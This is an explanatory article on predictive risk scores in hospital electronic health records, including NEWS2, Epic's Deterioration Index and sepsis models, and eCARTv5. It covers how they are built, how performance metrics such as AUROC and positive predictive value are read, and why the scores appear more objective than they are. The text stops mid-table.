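# Predictive risk scores in electronic health records: apparent objectivity, clinician attention and clinical judgment

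## How a risk score is made and shown in the patient record

A predictive risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome within a set time. A rule or statistical model computes it from the patient's recorded data. Doctors and nurses have worked out such scores on paper for decades. Many scores now run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic records a patient's measurements, orders, drugs and notes. The software recomputes them automatically, day and night. The most familiar are early warning scores, which estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate in hospital, usually defined as cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care, or death. Other scores estimate the risk of harm from medicines or the need for follow-up after discharge.

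In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia is in her third day on a general ward. At 10 p.m. the ward's patient list shows a risk score of 28 beside her name, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is 47 at 2 a.m. and 67 at 5 a.m. The hospital has set 65 as the threshold at which the software flags a patient, so a red marker now appears next to her name and the night doctor gets a message by phone. A program calculated the scores from three sets of vital signs taken by a nurse and one blood test from the laboratory, without anyone requesting an assessment.

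### What the record holds

More than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had a certified EHR by 2024, according to federal figures that Healthcare Innovation reported in *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*. These records hold fairly ordinary data. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) built a score at a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England. They used age, sex, specialty, frailty, vital signs, laboratory results, and time-stamped events such as admissions, ward transfers and operations.

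Joshi and colleagues left diagnoses out of their model because they could not extract them reliably. Doctors in Wigan often write diagnoses only in free-text notes during ward rounds, and clinical coders typically assign the final codes after the patient has left. The woman's diagnosis of pneumonia would therefore not be included in her score under that model.

Vital signs reach the record by two routes, which *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes for two hospitals in Queensland, Australia: the bedside monitor sends them, or a nurse types them in. Either way there are gaps, and the people who build a score need a rule for each gap. The usual one is to carry the last value forward. If a patient never had the test, the Wigan team sometimes put in a normal value, on the reasoning that doctors had seen no need to order it. Their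 model includes BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, although 92% of its values were missing. (Refitting the model without BNP made no material difference.)

### Three ways to build the number

The oldest way to build a risk score is to add up points. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is the standard on adult wards in England. Its points were set by expert opinion rather than by fitting a statistical model. A nurse measures six vital signs, each earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and the total determines the response. Joshi and colleagues put the threshold for an emergency response and continuous monitoring at 7 points. Here are the woman's readings through the night, with the points in brackets; she is breathing room air throughout.

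| | 22:00 | 02:00 | 05:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation, % | 96 (0) | 95 (1) | 93 (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 124 (0) | 116 (0) | 106 (1) |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 88 (0) | 98 (1) | 114 (2) |
| Consciousness | alert (0) | alert (0) | alert (0) |
| Temperature, °C | 37.8 (0) | 38.3 (1) | 38.6 (1) |
| NEWS2 total | 0 | 5 | 8 |

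The total at five o'clock is high because five of the six readings have drifted, though none dramatically, and anyone can look down the column and see which ones. The drawback of this simplicity is that NEWS2 ignores age, laboratory results and the patient's own baseline. Joshi and colleagues give the example of someone with a chronically high breathing rate, who can trigger the score repeatedly without getting any worse.

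A second construction lets a computer choose the weights. In a logistic regression, each measurement x gets a weight b, the program adds up the products, and a fixed curve squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

The developers find the weights by fitting the formula to past patients whose outcomes they know. The Epic Deterioration Index works this way. Epic Systems, which has the largest share of the US hospital EHR market, built the index into its software. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a logistic regression on 31 physiological measures that runs every 15 minutes for every inpatient and gives a score from 0 to 100. So the woman's index can change between nursing rounds if a new result has arrived since the last run.

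The third construction replaces the single weighted sum with decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fastest breathing rate of the past day was above 24 or the lowest blood pressure was below 100, and assigns a value to each final group. Gradient boosting adds up the values from many trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A heart rate of 114 can then count for more in a patient whose blood pressure is falling than in one whose pressure is steady, without anyone having specified that rule.

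eCARTv5 is a score of this type. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions in Illinois, using 97 inputs that include vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' assessments, the time of day and recent trends. They cut each hospital stay into blocks of eight hours and used the data at the start of a block to predict what happened within it. They treated physiologically impossible readings as missing. They also let blood gas and lactate results lapse after 24 hours, because doctors tend to order those tests only when a patient is already getting worse. The inputs that mattered most were the fastest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, the oxygen concentration the patient was receiving, the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and the heart rate. Three of the four come from vital signs that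 a nurse already charts for NEWS2: breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and heart rate. What the model adds is mostly memory and interaction, and the price is legibility: Churpek and colleagues concede that such models are hard to interpret, and that clinicians would need further tools to see what drives one patient's score.

### Why 67 out of 100 is not a 67% risk

A scale from 0 to 100 invites people to read the number as a percentage. For these scores that reading is badly wrong.

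eCARTv5 is the clearest case because its scaling is public. The model first computes a probability. AgileMD, the company behind the product, then rescales it by specificity, as it explained in its summary for the US Food and Drug Administration, which cleared the product in June 2024 and whose text Innolitics reproduces. A score of 93 means that roughly 93% of the scores with no deterioration after them were lower. It is a rank. Among scores of 93 or more, deterioration within 24 hours followed about 9%, and among scores of 97 or more, about 14%. The average makes the same point: in one health system where the software ran live, the mean score was 53, while across the whole live validation deterioration followed only 1.3% of scores. AgileMD does deal with this on the screen, by showing the observed rate of deterioration next to the scaled score.

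An Epic index score also does not equal the patient's percentage risk of deteriorating. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) tabulated outcomes for patients above various cut-offs in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. In one study, 14% of patients who scored 54 or more deteriorated, as did 16% of those who scored 60 or more in another. A third study found 74% at a cut-off of 69, but it included only patients with COVID-19, and the reviewers rated its risk of selection bias as high. No fixed conversion from index to risk would fit all three studies.

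The Wigan model's score is a unitless number that rises with risk, not a percentage. The team chose 50 as the cut-off for an amber alert and 80 for a red one.

### Who sees the score, and what it predicts

Holdsworth and colleagues went further and hid the number. They were preparing to use the Epic index on six general medicine units at a 605-bed academic hospital, and had judged that it did not separate patients well enough to justify showing individual scores. They worried that a doctor would think a patient scoring 78 was sicker than one scoring 70 when the data did not support that. The clinicians they consulted also generally preferred to hear only about high-risk patients. So the system flagged patients at a threshold of 65 and showed the same message for all of them, which said that within the next 6 to 18 hours the patient had a "1 in 5 chance" of needing intensive care or a rapid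 response team (a hospital team that comes to the bedside of a ward patient who may be deteriorating).

The flag took three forms. An icon in the patient list let doctors see all the high-risk patients at once. When a clinician opened a flagged patient's chart, a banner showed an explanation and suggested next steps. When a patient first crossed the threshold, a mobile device received an interruptive alert, a message that stops the clinician's work until it is answered. The plan was to send all three to physicians first and add nurses later, unit by unit.

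The outcome and the time window vary even among deterioration scores. Epic's index covers intensive care transfer, a cardiac arrest call, a rapid response call or death. Churpek and colleagues count only death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a common end point in the field. The window of 6 to 18 hours was a local choice, because the hospital's clinicians thought a warning less than six hours ahead would come too late to be useful. The ward's nurses and doctors read all of these scores.

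A score for adverse drug events predicts an injury that a medicine may cause, such as bleeding from a blood thinner, kidney damage or an opioid overdose. The period it covers depends on the drug. It might be a few days for an inpatient on an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, and many months for someone who takes opioids at home. The score is most useful to the prescriber and the pharmacist, who can change the dose or the drug.

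Scores for follow-up need usually predict whether a patient will be readmitted, often within 30 days of discharge. They go to the staff who plan discharges or telephone patients afterwards. A related model predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment on a given date, and a scheduling clerk may be the only person who sees its score. Readmissions and missed appointments also depend on things that vital signs don't measure, such as whether the patient has a lift to the clinic.

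### Measuring how well a score works

The standard measures are easiest to follow on one invented ward population. A model scores 1,000 patients once each. Over the period it covers, 50 of them deteriorate and 950 do not. The hospital flags everyone at or above its threshold, with this result:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
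| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both are calculated from patients' eventual outcomes, which nobody on the ward knows when the score appears.

A nurse looking at a flag needs to know how likely the flagged patient is to deteriorate. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, and here it is 30 of 125, or 24%. About three in four flags are false alarms, even with a specificity of 90%, because 10% of the 950 patients who do not deteriorate is more people than 60% of the 50 who do. Among the 875 unflagged patients, 20 deteriorate, or 2.3%. A flagged patient therefore has about ten times the risk of an unflagged one, but 40% of the patients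 who deteriorate are not flagged.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the score flags 6 patients who deteriorate and 99 who do not, so the positive predictive value falls to 6%. The rarity of the outcome accounts for much of the low figure for eCARTv5. Churpek and colleagues also counted scores, about 133 million from 1.8 million admissions in the validation on past data, whereas the invented example counts patients. Percentages based on scores are not directly comparable with percentages based on patients.

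Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more true cases. When Churpek and colleagues raised theirs from 93 to 97, the positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, while sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. If we know only whether each patient was flagged, and count ties as half, the AUROC is 0.75; the underlying scores could give a higher or lower figure. Churpek and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for the original NEWS on their retrospective data. Some external validations of commercial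 scores have found worse performance than the developers reported.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. That match is called calibration. Suppose the model gave each of the 125 flagged patients a risk of 24%. Thirty of them deteriorated, so the prediction was right for that group. If the model had given them all 48%, the ranking and the AUROC would be the same, but a doctor reading the number would think the risk was twice as high as it was. In live use, eCARTv5 was well calibrated at low scores but underestimated the risk at high ones. None of these measures shows whether patients fare better when a hospital uses the score, and finding that out takes a different kind of study.

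### How many hospitals use and test such models

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models that display their output in the EHR or in an app linked to it, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using these models in 2024, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks.

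*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports lower figures from the 2025 round of the survey: 69% of hospitals used predictive models of any kind, and 57% used ones integrated with the record. The difference probably does not reflect a fall in use. The 2024 question included apps that staff launch from the record, whereas the 2025 survey asked about integrated and non-integrated tools separately, so the 57% and the 71% from 2024 do not measure the same thing. In response to another 2025 question, 70% of all hospitals reported predicting health trajectories or risks for inpatients, and 59% reported identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

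The most recent figures on local testing are the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 82% had checked accuracy on their own data for at least some models, and 71% had done so for all or most. 74% had checked at least some models for bias, such as different error rates between racial groups. 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. About half of hospitals answered the survey, typically through a chief information officer, and they reported whether they had evaluated their models but not what they found. Among hospitals that used models, 76% of those in multi-hospital systems had checked all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

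## Why a score looks objective, and the choices inside it

Hospitals have good reason to test a score on their own patients, but the number on the screen does not look as if it needs testing. It comes from software, nobody on the ward chose it, and everyone who opens the chart sees the same number. People who call such a number objective may mean any of three things.

People who call a risk score objective may mean one of three things. They may mean that it is uniform, with one procedure applied to everyone, so two patients with the same readings get the same score regardless of which nurse is on duty. They may mean that it is accurate, so patients with high scores deteriorate more often, and by about as much as the score implies. Or they may mean that it is neutral, so nobody had to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more patient. An assessment can easily have one of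 these properties without another. A program that gave every patient a 40 would be uniform but useless, and an experienced nurse can be accurate without following any procedure she could write down.

### Where the ideal comes from

In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) argue that the modern word "objectivity" combines ideas with separate histories. They trace one of these, mechanical objectivity, which was the ambition of many nineteenth-century scientists to record nature without human interpretation. Their evidence is scientific atlases, the illustrated books that taught anatomists what a typical liver looks like. Early atlas makers chose their typical specimens openly and took pride in the judgment this required. Their successors saw that judgment as a temptation and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Both groups cared about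 accuracy, but only the later one tried to exclude the scientist's judgment from the images, so Daston and Galison treat accuracy and objectivity as separate concerns that could conflict.

Nineteenth-century scientists admired machines as patient, tireless and always alert, unlike human observers, whose attention wandered. A program that recalculates an early warning score for every inpatient through the night could be praised in the same terms. Scientists even counted a machine's inability to judge in its favour, because they had learned to distrust judgment.

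In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) restates the thesis of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) about who demands numbers and why. He calls quantification a "technology of distance". People in a small group who know each other's work can rely on tacit skill, but outsiders want explicit rules, especially when they distrust the people in charge. In the 1920s and 1930s, American accountants argued that figures mislead without an expert to interpret them. Regulators were worried about investors' confidence and imposed standard categories anyway.

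One of Porter's cases bears directly on hospital scores. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed cost-benefit analysis while electricity companies, railways and rival agencies challenged its figures. Around 1940, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. Each calculated the benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. The disagreement came from choices within the methods, which an outsider would have trouble finding. Porter similarly says that accountants' routine computations conceal "many surreptitious acts of judgment".

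In IAI's *Trust in numbers*, he describes relying on numbers as a more or less conscious decision "to put aside complications in order to reduce ambiguity", rather than mere gullibility. That decision can be sensible on a busy ward, provided somebody remembers the complications.

### The argument a user accepts without stating it

A doctor who glances at a score and takes it as objective is relying on an argument that goes roughly like this:

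1. The inputs are recorded facts.
2. The formula treats every patient alike.
3. The developers fitted the formula to what really happened to past patients.
4. So the number is objective.

The claim about inputs is true of a heart rate from a monitor. Other inputs record what staff did. Epic's first model for sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of that score reflected a doctor's existing suspicion. Some inputs are assumptions, such as the normal values that the Wigan developers sometimes filled in for tests nobody had ordered.

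Whether an input is available can depend on things unrelated to how sick a patient is, such as how quickly the hospital's laboratory returns a blood count. Epic's second sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 10% at the Emory hospitals in Atlanta because those patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

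The formula does treat every patient alike, in that equal inputs give equal outputs. It does not follow that it works equally well for everyone. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied a single threshold of 25 to the second sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston. It flagged 67% of the sepsis cases among patients over 69 and 35% of those among patients under 34. It also flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, against fewer than 1% of the younger ones. (The younger group had only 54 cases, so its 35% is a rough figure.)

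"What really happened" is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone can verify a death, but most of the other outcomes that developers use are staff decisions or labels that somebody assembles from the record afterwards. A move to intensive care, for example, depends on a doctor asking for it and a bed being free. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, met this problem twice when they tested the Epic Deterioration Index at eight hospitals in Minnesota. Epic had trained the index partly on rapid response calls, but the hospitals' record system did not store those calls in a usable form, so the researchers left them out of their definition of deterioration. They also found that the share of deteriorations the index caught among American Indian and Alaska Native patients was about 0.64 times the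 share among White patients. They could not tell whether the model was at fault. If the hospitals sent White patients to intensive care sooner at the same level of illness, a good model would show the same gap.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the score is uniform. Its accuracy still has to be measured at each hospital. The score is also no longer neutral once somebody sets a threshold, because choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught.

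### What uniformity is good for

Uniformity is still worth having. Nurses and doctors often fail to recognize that a patient is deteriorating, as Byrd and colleagues note from earlier research, and they do better when an electronic warning system gives them information. They also differ in when they act. At five in the morning, one nurse would call the doctor about the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia and another would wait for the six o'clock round. A NEWS2 total of 8 warrants an emergency response whichever nurse is on duty, and a breathing rate of 24 adds the same 2 points however much or little the patient complains.

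In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, Porter says that rule-bound rigor "enforces a kind of equality" because nobody gets special treatment. He draws a comparison with income tax. Wise officials with full discretion might set each person's tax more fairly than the tax code does, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

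How much a rule adds probably depends on who is working together. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights Porter's point that high-energy physicists, at the top of a very mathematical field, rely heavily on what they personally know of one another. A surgical team that has worked together for ten years may do the same. A general ward at night, with an agency nurse and a doctor who covers four other wards, is much closer to the world of strangers Porter describes, and a shared rule helps more there.

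The drawback of a shared rule is that everyone who uses it also gets its mistakes. A badly chosen weight in a vendor's formula affects every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor who underrates a fast breathing rate puts only her own patients at risk. The choices people make when they build the formula therefore matter.

### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis is a good example because no single measurement settles whether a patient has it. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who helped evaluate Epic's first model, says in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's IHPI, that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is unfolding. Anyone training or testing a model therefore has to write a rule that decides which past patients had sepsis and when it began.

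Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and got 0.63, a poor result for a widely used product. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases. The positive predictive value was 12%, and 5.4% of unflagged patients developed sepsis. Flagged patients therefore had roughly double the risk of unflagged patients, compared with ten times the risk in the invented ward of 1,000 patients.

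Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic was not wrong in its analysis, and that Epic and the Michigan team differed over the definition of onset and timing. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that billing habits differ between departments and hospitals, and that a model built this way predicts the sepsis clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The team also accepted diagnosis codes, but only together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. It excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

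The definition may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.76, because Epic and Michigan also studied different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the definition from that of the patients in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran Epic's second model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, then evaluated the same scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions.

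| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | research | Medicare quality reporting | CDC surveillance |
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median hours from arrival to onset | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

In the same patient records, at least 3,466 visits count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its flags were most often right under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. This is partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis. Accurate figures from this table could therefore give quite different impressions of the model, depending on which are quoted.

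### The second sepsis model at four health systems

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, just after each had switched it on, and used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout. For comparison, they used the threshold at each health system that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

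| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC, one result per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, one result per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, every score, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value, every score, next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

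The second model outperformed the first at every site and threshold. The first, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. But the second model still produces many false alarms. Even when each encounter is counted only once, about three-quarters or more of flagged patients never developed sepsis. Staff who checked every score above the threshold would review 21 to 35 scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Alerts were also most frequent just after admission.

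Two features of the study design probably make the model look slightly better than it is. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a missed case. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics later used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but respond that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and that all four systems had already been getting alerts from the older model.

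### Which patients, how far ahead, and what to count

The table also shows how much an accuracy figure depends on which patients it includes. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community and safety-net hospitals and saw most sepsis begin in the emergency department. It did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose large academic centres treat more complicated patients. The first model had shown the same pattern. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which that model performed worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once.

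The starkest example comes from Dutta and colleagues, who report an AUROC of 0.89 across everyone who came to the hospital. In 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the group a ward doctor sees, the AUROC was 0.75. Including thousands of people with sprained wrists raises the AUROC because it adds many pairs of patients that are easy to rank. Both figures are valid, but a triage nurse would want the one for everybody and a ward doctor the one for admitted patients.

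The developer also has to choose how far ahead to predict. Epic trained its Deterioration Index on escalation of care within 12 hours or death within 38. When Byrd and colleagues tried a range of horizons in Minnesota, the AUROC for mechanical ventilation fell from 0.85 at 3 hours to 0.68 at 72 hours, while for death it stayed near 0.87 at every horizon. With the sepsis model, the horizon changes how often an alert counts as correct. Of the scores above the threshold in Oregon, 2% came within 4 hours of sepsis, and 26% came at some point before sepsis during the same stay.

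The most technical choice is what to count, and it can change the result as much as any other. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. An evaluator can reduce each hospital stay to one result or judge every score separately. Suppose a patient's score crosses the sepsis threshold on Monday at noon and drops back below it by evening, and he develops sepsis on Friday. Counting by stay, as Wong and colleagues did in their main analysis, treats this as a correct prediction with four days' warning. Counting by score with a 12-hour horizon treats Monday's alerts as false alarms and Friday morning's low scores as misses. Such cases are common enough to matter. In Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients were first flagged more than 81 hours before sepsis.

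Tuttle and colleagues compared both methods on one set of 31,951 hospitalizations. The second sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one when they counted by stay, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when they counted by score. They argue that the usual method, counting by stay, is biased in the model's favour. In the count by stay, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, which excluded any false alarms from earlier in the stay, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Choosing scores this way requires knowing whether the patient developed sepsis, which a doctor looking at an alert doesn't yet know. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so the software had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

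The fall to 0.62 is unusually steep. At Mass General Brigham, counting by score lowered the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.84, with a horizon of 8 hours. Some of the difference may come from local retraining, which the Boston hospitals had not done, and some from the method. Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission, calculated performance separately for each hour and averaged the results, so distinguishing a new arrival from someone on day three did not improve the model's result. They also measured organ failure with a shorter bedside scale than Wong's team did, although both called the result Sepsis-3. The Tuttle paper is a preprint from one health system, and the size of the drop may not hold elsewhere.

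Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come closer to the onset. If they are right, reducing the burden on staff in this way also removes much of the system's ability to warn them of sepsis.

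Counting by score can give a higher or lower figure than counting by stay. In Minnesota, the Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.76 by score and 0.69 by stay. Epic switched to counting by score in late 2022, saying that this better matches what clinicians experience, and its reported average for the index fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

### Thresholds, colours and decimals

The threshold is the choice that affects staff most directly, and the hospital usually sets it. Epic suggested starting at 25. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would flag patients at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients, so a score of 30 does not mean quite the same thing at both. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory and kept her old sense of a worrying score would be badly misled.

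Byrd and colleagues show how the aim determines the number. They picked thresholds for the Deterioration Index with three different goals.

| Goal | Threshold | Share of cases caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch half of the cases | 37.4 | 50% | 2% |
| Balance the two shares | 63.9 | 11% | 8% |
| Have one flag in ten be right | 68.3 | 8% | 10% |

The choice between these rows can't be made from statistics alone, because it depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with sending a nurse to the wrong bed, and on how many nurses there are. The middle threshold is close to the 65 at which Holdsworth's hospital showed doctors its "1 in 5 chance" message. In Minnesota, only 8% of scores at about that level were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. Counting by score and leaving out rapid response calls could account for much of the gap between 8% and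 1 in 5, but a doctor reading the message couldn't know that.

The colours come from the same kind of decision. Epic lets hospitals set a medium-risk and a high-risk threshold for the index, and the Wigan team chose its own cut-offs for amber and red. The woman with pneumonia is red at 67 and a man at 64 would have no marker, although no study cited here suggests that their risks differ by any useful amount. The threshold of 63.9 is the score at which one formula for balancing two kinds of error peaked in one set of patients, but the decimal point makes it look more like a measurement. The index consistently overestimated risk in those same patients.

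### Six scores on the same patients

If the number were a plain fact about the patient, two good scores should pick out roughly the same people. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* allows a check, because it applied six scores to the same 362,926 admissions at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses. The six were eCARTv5, the Epic index, both versions of NEWS, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which is another simple points system, and the Rothman Index, a commercial product. In 16,693 admissions, the patient died on a ward or was transferred from a ward to intensive care. The counts and hours in this table use thresholds matched to the specificity of a NEWS total of 7.

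| Score | AUROC | Admissions flagged | Deteriorations flagged beforehand | Median warning, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50,512 | 10,924 | 6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 5 |

NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better than the Epic index. The difference in AUROC was small, but NEWS scored higher at all seven campuses. At these thresholds, NEWS flagged at least 13,495 admissions that the Epic index did not, and at least 2,271 of the patients who deteriorated were among them. The Epic index flagged fewer people overall at these thresholds, but at the lower, moderate-risk thresholds it flagged about 6,000 more admissions than NEWS and still caught 370 fewer deteriorations, so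 a stricter threshold does not explain its worse performance.

Each score applies its own rule consistently, but the rules differ, so whether a patient at Yale was labeled high-risk could depend on which product the hospital had bought.

Some of the researchers are affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCARTv5. The team chose the outcome that eCARTv5 was trained to predict and the Epic index was not, which gives eCARTv5 an advantage of unknown size in the ranking. The choice of outcome does much less to explain why NEWS outperformed the Epic index, because NEWS was not fitted to any outcome.

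### Epic's models across many hospitals

By 2025 there were enough independent tests of Epic's predictive models to pool their results. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a 2026 meta-analysis covered 22 studies of five Epic models, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.76 for a model of end-of-life care needs, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. The averages for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models were below the range Epic had reported.

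For sepsis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The heterogeneity index, which estimates how much of the spread between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The studies also used three different thresholds.

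An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can adapt to local patients and has undergone independent validation at four health systems, in the study by Wong's team. The spokesperson also said that Epic already advises customers to validate locally. The reply is partly fair for sepsis, since the second model is clearly better, though the same validation found low positive predictive values and a heavy load of alerts. It is a weaker reason to set aside the older results, because many organizations still used the first model. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

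## When the score repeats what clinicians already suspect

Many entries in a health record reflect what staff already suspect, including antibiotics, which the first Epic sepsis model used as a predictor. A heart rate describes the patient's body, but a request for a lactate test, which doctors use to look for tissues that are short of oxygen, is in the record because somebody was worried. Epic's second sepsis model still uses both kinds of entry. Dutta and colleagues list drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments among its inputs, along with vital signs and laboratory values.

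Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call the entries that come from a clinician's decision "clinician-initiated data". If a doctor orders a blood test that isn't routine for such patients, the order is clinician-initiated, but the result isn't, because it depends on the patient's blood. A test that everyone on the ward gets before the morning round isn't clinician-initiated either, because nobody had to decide whether this particular patient needed it.

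### From a nurse's worry to a higher score

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia is on a ward where staff take routine vital signs at 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the hospital's model uses the readings, how often they are taken, and test orders.

| Time | What happens | What enters the record |
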